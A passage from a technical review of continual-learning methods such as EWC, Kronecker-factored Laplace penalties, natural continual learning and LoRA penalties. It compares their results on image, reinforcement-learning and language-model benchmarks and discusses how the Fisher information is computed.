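With Kronecker factors, the online scheme reached a mean accuracy of over 90% across the 50 tasks, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data together. The choice of curvature made the largest difference. The single penalty also did better than per-task penalties, particularly with a diagonal curvature.

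Recomputing the curvature made no significant difference, at least in this experiment. This supports online EWC's shortcut of reusing the old values.

The diagonal version did worse because no tested value of λ balanced its accuracy on the first and latest tasks, as expected from the example with correlated inputs. At λ = 1, both versions learned the newest task well and gradually forgot the first, though the Kronecker version forgot it more slowly. At λ = 100, both remembered the first task but had trouble learning new ones. With Kronecker factors, λ = 3 gave similar accuracy on the first and latest tasks, and also the best average.

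Two NeurIPS reviewers raised concerns about the experiment, and one was surprised that EWC and Synaptic Intelligence did so much worse than in their original papers. In a footnote to the conference version, Ritter and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used fewer tasks and much larger networks. The large gap may therefore be specific to networks with limited capacity.

The other reviewer disliked that the method depends on a validation set and is very sensitive to λ. The tuning departs further from sequential learning than this suggests, because Ritter and colleagues chose λ, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule by the validation error over all 50 tasks at the end of training. A system that learns its tasks one at a time could not do this. The comparison between methods is still fair because they tuned every method this way, but the 90% is an optimistic estimate of what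 the method would achieve in use.

### What the best λ reveals

Ritter and colleagues conclude from the best value of 3 that even the Kronecker-factored Gaussian is too wide, meaning it overestimates the uncertainty about the weights. They suggest that a better approximation could improve the results further, or that the method needs a lot of data to estimate the interactions well.

Another possible cause is the Fisher information. When a classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the Fisher information is close to zero. The penalty then underestimates how fast the loss rises once the weights have moved some distance, and treating interactions better would not fix this.

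A best λ above 1 doesn't prove that the Gaussian is too wide, because λ can also compensate for problems with the optimizer. *Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) constructs small problems in which the penalty is exact but gradient descent still causes forgetting. In one, the network temporarily forgets the first task on its way to the joint optimum. In another, the second task's loss has more than one minimum, and training ends at one where the network has forgotten the first task.

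Exact curvature at the anchor also does not guarantee good retention. According to *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023), a penalty weighted by the full Fisher matrix always prevents forgetting in linear regression, but not always in linear classification. The paper includes two classification problems with two weights each, and the penalty prevents forgetting in only one. A quadratic penalty can reproduce the squared error of a linear model everywhere because that error is exactly quadratic, but a classification loss is not quadratic.

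### Two halves of MNIST

The second experiment had only two tasks, classifying the digits 0 to 4 and then the digits 5 to 9. The network had to choose among all ten digits in both tasks. Training on the first task pushes the biases for the missing digits to very negative values, and correcting them during the second can easily suppress the first five digits.

Lee and colleagues had earlier reported an accuracy of 52.72% for EWC on this problem and 94.12% for their own method, incremental moment matching. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors* (2017) also cites these figures. A network that can classify only one of the two halves scores about 50%.

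With two tasks there is only one old anchor, so the per-task, online and recomputed schemes are identical, and the diagonal version is EWC. Ritter and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000,000 and averaged over ten runs. Their EWC did much better than Lee and colleagues had reported, though not as well as incremental moment matching. Since the method was the same, the improvement must come from the tuning, the training procedure or the smaller network. The Kronecker-factored version did only slightly better than the diagonal one. It worked best with a lower λ, which fits the idea that it approximates the posterior better.

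### Five image datasets

The last experiment used tasks that differ in content and difficulty. A small convolutional network learned five datasets in the order of the table's columns: handwritten digits, letters in various fonts, items of clothing, house numbers from street photographs, and photographs of animals and vehicles. Each dataset has ten classes and about 50,000 training images. The network had a separate output layer for each task. The table gives the test accuracy (%) on each dataset after training on all five.

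| Method | MNIST | notMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 87.27 | 79.12 | 84.61 | 77.44 | 57.61 | 77.21 |
| Per-task, diagonal (EWC) | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 | 82.96 |
| Per-task, Kronecker | 97.85 | 94.92 | 89.31 | 85.75 | 58.78 | 85.32 |
| Recomputed, diagonal | 96.56 | 92.33 | 89.27 | 78.00 | 56.57 | 82.55 |
| Recomputed, Kronecker | 97.90 | 94.88 | 90.08 | 85.24 | 58.63 | 85.35 |
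| Online, diagonal | 96.48 | 93.41 | 88.09 | 81.79 | 53.80 | 82.71 |
| Online, Kronecker | 97.17 | 94.78 | 90.36 | 85.59 | 59.11 | 85.40 |

Here the gain came from the Kronecker-factored curvature, which raised the mean by 2.4 to 2.8 points in all three schemes. Replacing the per-task penalties with a single one changed the mean little, lowering it by 0.25 points with a diagonal curvature and raising it by 0.08 points with Kronecker factors. Ritter and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs for these figures, so differences that small could easily be chance.

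Adding Kronecker factors to EWC mainly improved accuracy on the later tasks, by 6.0 points on SVHN and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. The gain was less than 0.2 points on each of the first three datasets, which EWC already retained well. EWC was weaker at learning the harder tasks that followed, as one would expect if its penalty restricts changes that would not harm the old tasks. Synaptic Intelligence learned CIFAR-10 almost as well as the Kronecker versions but forgot much more of the first two datasets.

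On permuted MNIST, by contrast, the single penalty clearly helped the diagonal version. That sequence was ten times as long, so double counting early tasks had more time to do harm, and its tasks shared every layer of a small network. The diagonal approximation may also make the double counting worse. The bias arises only where tasks overlap, and a diagonal curvature penalizes changes in directions that a task does not depend on, which makes tasks appear to overlap more than they do. This would explain why the choice of anchor mattered less with Kronecker factors.

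## Independent tests and later uses, 2020 to 2026

### Kronecker factors in a 50-layer network

Ritter and colleagues had tested their penalty only on small networks. Deeper image classifiers usually contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each unit's activations using their mean and standard deviation over the current mini-batch, the group of examples processed in one training step. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning with Extended Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, showed that these layers invalidate the Kronecker factorization, whose derivation assumes that an example's loss depends only on that example's activations. With batch normalization, the loss depends on every example in the mini-batch, so the Hessian has a term for every pair of examples.

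A mini-batch of N examples has N² pairs, and factorizing each separately would take about N² times as much memory and computation. But random sampling makes many of the pairs statistically identical. Lee and colleagues sorted the pairs into five groups, factorized each group and combined the results into a correction that only doubles both.

Lee and colleagues also changed the quantities that the penalty applies to. A batch normalization layer in effect multiplies a weight w by a learned scale s and divides it by the standard deviation σ. Only the combined value sw/σ affects the network's output, and σ shifts as soon as a new task's data arrive. They penalized changes to the combined value, so w and s could adjust to cancel the shift. On permuted MNIST, penalizing each quantity separately made accuracy much worse.

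The main test took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it on three datasets of birds, cars and flowers, in all six possible orders. A fixed balance gave every task equal weight, as in Huszár's single penalty. An adaptive balance rescaled the penalty and the new task's loss during training to keep their values similar. The table gives the final accuracy (%).

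| Curvature and balance | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original factors, fixed | 50.37 | 70.49 | 85.98 | 88.45 |
| Corrected factors, fixed | 61.15 | 78.97 | 85.91 | 91.84 |
| Original factors, adaptive | 65.31 | 80.09 | 87.35 | 92.14 |
| Corrected factors, adaptive | 66.57 | 80.30 | 88.07 | 92.56 |

The correction raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.8 points with the fixed balance but by only 1.3 with the adaptive balance, so reweighting old against new tasks can make up for most of the error in the curvature estimate. Unlike Ritter and colleagues, Lee and colleagues chose all settings without using old data. Their comparison shows that Kronecker factors can work in a deep network, but it does not show that they beat EWC there because it includes no diagonal penalty.

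### One pair of factors, and safer steps

The Kronecker method's storage still grew with the number of tasks. Kao and colleagues avoided this by fitting a single new pair of factors after every task. They chose the pair that minimized the KL divergence between its Gaussian and the Gaussian whose precision is the true sum of the old and new curvature. This took a few tens of iterations per task. Adding the factors, as Ritter and colleagues had suggested, gave roughly the right pattern of entries but a less accurate scale.

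Their main change was to the training steps. They write μ and Λ for the mean and precision after the earlier tasks. With learning rate η, natural continual learning updates the parameters by

θ ← θ + η[Λ⁻¹∇log p(D | θ) − (θ − μ)]

where D is the new task's data. Ordinary gradient descent on the penalized loss would use the same expression multiplied by Λ. Suppose that the new task pulls equally hard in two directions, and that the old tasks have curvature 100 in one and 1 in the other. The pull then produces a step 100 times smaller in the first direction. The update stops where the expression in brackets is zero, which is also where the slope of the penalized loss is zero. The possible end points are therefore the same as before, but the network takes a different path and may reach a different one.

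Kao and colleagues compared this method with online EWC and with the Kronecker penalty under ordinary training, using split MNIST and split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into tasks. In the "task known" columns, the network is given the task each test image comes from. In the "task unknown" columns, it isn't, but it only has to output the class's position within its task, such as the first or second digit of a pair. In the "all classes" columns, it has to identify the class from among those of every task. The table gives the average accuracy (%) after the last task.

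| Method | MNIST, task known | MNIST, task unknown | MNIST, all classes | CIFAR, task known | CIFAR, task unknown | CIFAR, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.6 | 59.5 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Online EWC | 98.7 | 63.4 | 20.1 | 75.4 | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Kronecker penalty | 99.0 | 67.9 | 20.0 | 76.6 | 26.6 | 7.6 |
| Natural continual learning | 99.6 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
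| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The Kronecker penalty did better than online EWC in the first two settings, by 0.4 to 6.6 points, which supports the 2018 claim about curvature. Neither penalty helped when the model had to choose among all classes. Changing the steps made a much larger difference than changing the curvature, adding 23.6 points on split MNIST when the task was unknown.

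In a further experiment, Kao and colleagues tested why the Kronecker penalty often needs a high λ. In recurrent networks learning six tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, the penalty failed at λ = 1 and worked well at 100 to 1,000. They trained these networks with Adam, an optimizer that takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have recently been large. Using a large λ only to set Adam's step sizes, while keeping λ = 1 in the gradient itself, was enough to overcome most of the forgetting. A high λ therefore helps partly by making Adam take smaller steps.

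### Re-running the reinforcement-learning methods

Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021) wrote their own versions of EWC, online EWC and Progress & Compress for *CORA*, a set of reinforcement learning benchmarks, because they knew of no public code. They tested these versions on the six Atari games that Schwarz and colleagues had used and on six Procgen games, which have randomly generated levels. They also tested CLEAR, which stores old experience and trains on it again.

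Their forgetting measure is how far the score on one game falls below its earlier peak after training on another game. A drop equal to the agent's best score on that game counts as 10.

| Forgetting | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Online EWC | Progress & Compress | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Atari games, average | 5.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Space Invaders, learned first | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
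| Hero, learned fourth | 7.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Six Procgen games, average | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Powers and colleagues found that EWC failed to learn the later Atari games. It therefore had little to forget, which explains why it appears to forget far less than its two successors and why its score on Hero is 0.0. The result agrees with the 2018 experiments in which EWC reached only about half the normal score on a new game.

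At least part of EWC's advantage is real, because it also forgot less on Space Invaders, the first game, which the agents learned before any penalty restricted them. Online EWC forgot more of that game than plain fine-tuning did.

In Powers and colleagues' experiment, Progress & Compress mostly kept its ability to learn new games but forgot more than Schwarz and colleagues had reported. Schwarz and colleagues collected a full set of game frames for each of the two phases, while Powers and colleagues split one set between the phases so that every method had the same amount of experience. Powers and colleagues were also limited to two visits to each Atari game instead of five, and they used a different implementation of the underlying learning algorithm.

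On Procgen, with the full five visits, Progress & Compress forgot almost as little as CLEAR, even though it stored no old experience. Neither form of EWC reduced forgetting there. Low forgetting can again reflect poor learning, but Progress & Compress learned Bigfish, a game that CLEAR failed to learn. The Procgen results are therefore the better evidence for using two networks.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

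The results of all these methods also depend on how the code computes the Fisher values. The exact computation takes a squared gradient for every possible label of each training example and weights it by the network's predicted probability for that label. Many implementations take shortcuts. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* compares five versions on split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each, with the task known at test time. All five use a single penalty at the latest anchor, each with its own best λ. The table gives the mean accuracy over 30 runs, with its standard error, and the total training time.

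| Fisher computation | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 ± 0.7 | 668 |
| One label drawn from the network's predictions | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 817 |
| Correct label only | 83.3 ± 0.8 | 817 |
| Correct label only, gradients combined in batches of 128 | 83.4 ± 0.7 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 627 |

The last shortcut adds up the gradients of 128 examples before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average of the squares is 1 but the square of the sum is 0. This shortcut is probably the most common version, because the libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use it. The exact computation scored 1.5 points higher, but that is less than twice the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, an exact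 computation on 500 examples adds almost no computation, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

The effect on λ was clearer. On split MNIST, all five versions scored within 0.2 points of each other at their best λ, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude higher than the exact version did. Copying λ from a paper that used a different implementation can therefore make EWC look much worse than it is.

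### Examples that the network already fits

Another drawback of the empirical Fisher, which uses only the correct label, is that it gives even less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct label a probability p. For the score that separates the two classes, the exact Fisher value is p(1 − p) and the empirical value is (1 − p)². An example at p = 0.6 therefore counts about 24 times as much as one at p = 0.99 under the exact formula, but 1,600 times as much under the empirical one.

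By the end of training, a network usually fits most examples with high confidence, which tends to make the Fisher values very small. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that EWC therefore gives too little protection to the weights behind the network's best predictions. Very small Fisher values would also help explain the large penalty strengths in Kao and colleagues' experiments. Their best λ for online EWC on split MNIST was at least 10⁸, whereas the strict derivation would give at most the number of examples per task, about 12,000.

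A larger λ can offset Fisher values that are uniformly too small, but it cannot correct the uneven weighting of examples. Liu and Chang's fix, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every class score when computing importance. This gives the highest-scoring class the lowest probability, so a confident, correct prediction produces a large gradient. The resulting values no longer estimate the curvature of the loss, so the Laplace derivation does not justify them.

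They tested the repair on networks that had to choose among all classes seen so far. In one set of experiments, the networks learned half the classes first and the rest in five further tasks. The table gives the final accuracy (%).

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Online EWC | 29.7 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| EWC-DR | 50.2 | 66.2 | 38.2 |

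Online EWC also beat EWC in the other 15 combinations of dataset and task sequence. These results don't test Huszár's argument about anchors, because ordinary EWC in Liu and Chang's formula already has a single anchor at the latest parameters, with importance values from the previous task's data. Online EWC probably did better because it also keeps the importance values of earlier tasks.

The repair also helped a model that learned four tasks combining images and text. Its average accuracy after the last task rose from 43.0% to 52.6%, while its accuracy on the newest task stayed at about 59%.

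Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to the size of each example's gradient at the network's output. He divides each example's contribution to the penalty by the square of that size plus a small constant, to avoid dividing by values near zero. Most examples then have similar weight, and the method works for any differentiable loss, not just classification.

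The weighting matters because mislabelled examples can dominate the importance in EWC's matrix. Wiest trained a small network after flipping 5% of the labels. The network fit the mislabelled examples badly, so their gradients were large, and they supplied 78% of the total importance. After the repair, they supplied only 5%.

In his most careful test, Wiest chose λ on validation data and compared the repair with EWC over ten class orders of ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark. The repair raised accuracy by 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The two methods did not clearly differ on the language benchmark TRACE. A separate comparison of the best settings in five fields gave mixed results. In image segmentation, the repair raised a score for overlap with the correct regions from 9.5% to 46.8%, but in forecasting its error was slightly higher than EWC's.

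In that comparison, EWC-DR also scored below ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R, at 56.9% against 59.8%. The gains in Liu and Chang's tests are far larger than Wiest's two points. A weak baseline may account for some of the difference, since Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that combine gradients before squaring them.

### Protecting language models with low-rank adapters

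Large language models present the same problem when developers fine-tune them for a narrow purpose, because the models lose some of their general ability. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

If the layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training then changes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product BA can alter every weight of the layer, so the model can still forget.

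Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied the penalties to the product BA, the layer's total change from its anchor. They estimated the curvature from 20,000 samples of the original training text, then fine-tuned two OPT language models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on several tasks. The table gives the models' perplexity on the kind of text they were originally trained on, after fine-tuning on two of these tasks, MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and WikiText-103 (predicting text from Wikipedia articles). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

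| Penalty | 350M, MNLI | 350M, WikiText-103 | 1.3B, MNLI | 1.3B, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.40 | 15.40 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| None | 523.7 | 31.74 | 23.55 | 24.32 |
| Equal for all weights | 33.65 | 20.61 | 15.66 | 15.93 |
| Diagonal (EWC) | 18.67 | 16.87 | 11.72 | 13.45 |
| Kronecker | 17.24 | 16.08 | 11.45 | 11.55 |

The Kronecker penalty preserved the most in all four cases while doing little to impair learning. On MNLI, the smaller model reached an accuracy of 84.2% with it and 83.3% with no penalty. The diagonal version provided most of the benefit, however, and on another task the larger model did marginally better with it. Chen and Garner chose each λ by checking both the new task and the original text, so their results depend on some access to old data.

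Ritter and colleagues had suspected that Kronecker factors need a lot of data. With only 20 samples, the smaller model's perplexity after MNLI was indeed worse with Kronecker factors (21.39) than with the diagonal version (18.63). With 200 samples, the Kronecker version was better, at 17.60 against 18.50. Computation is a bigger drawback. By Chen and Garner's formulas, for a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, the Kronecker factors take twice as much memory as the diagonal values, and evaluating the penalty takes about 2,000 times as many operations.

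The difference between the penalties was larger in speech synthesis. Chen and Garner adapted a speech model to one speaker with an Indian accent and scored how closely its output resembled that speaker and nine others, with higher scores for closer matches.

| Model | Target speaker | Nine other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.216 | 0.293 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.654 | 0.203 |
| LoRA with diagonal penalty | 0.633 | 0.224 |
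| LoRA with Kronecker penalty | 0.648 | 0.280 |

A diagonal penalty ten times stronger raised the score for the other speakers to 0.270 but lowered the target speaker's to 0.575. Ritter and colleagues had found the same trade-off on permuted MNIST. Chen and Garner's experiments each have only one fine-tuning step, so they test the choice of curvature but not the single anchor or the decay.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, penalize changes to the LoRA matrices A and B instead of changes to their product. Their method, LaLoRA, anchors both matrices at their starting values, which are random for A and zero for B. It estimates the curvature from a small amount of data used in place of the original training text, which developers often can't obtain. When Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama language model for mathematical reasoning,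 LaLoRA gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than methods that ignore curvature. Changing λ, the strength of the penalty, shifted this balance.

LaLoRA can use a diagonal penalty, separate Kronecker factors for A and B, or a larger set of factors that also covers interactions between A and B. For the 4,096-wide layer, the diagonal version stores 131,072 values, compared with 16.8 million for a diagonal penalty on the whole layer. Penalizing only A and B saves almost no memory in the Kronecker versions if they store their factors in full, because A still has 4,096 inputs and B still has 4,096 outputs. Each therefore needs a 4,096 × 4,096 factor, and the two together hold about 33.6 million values.
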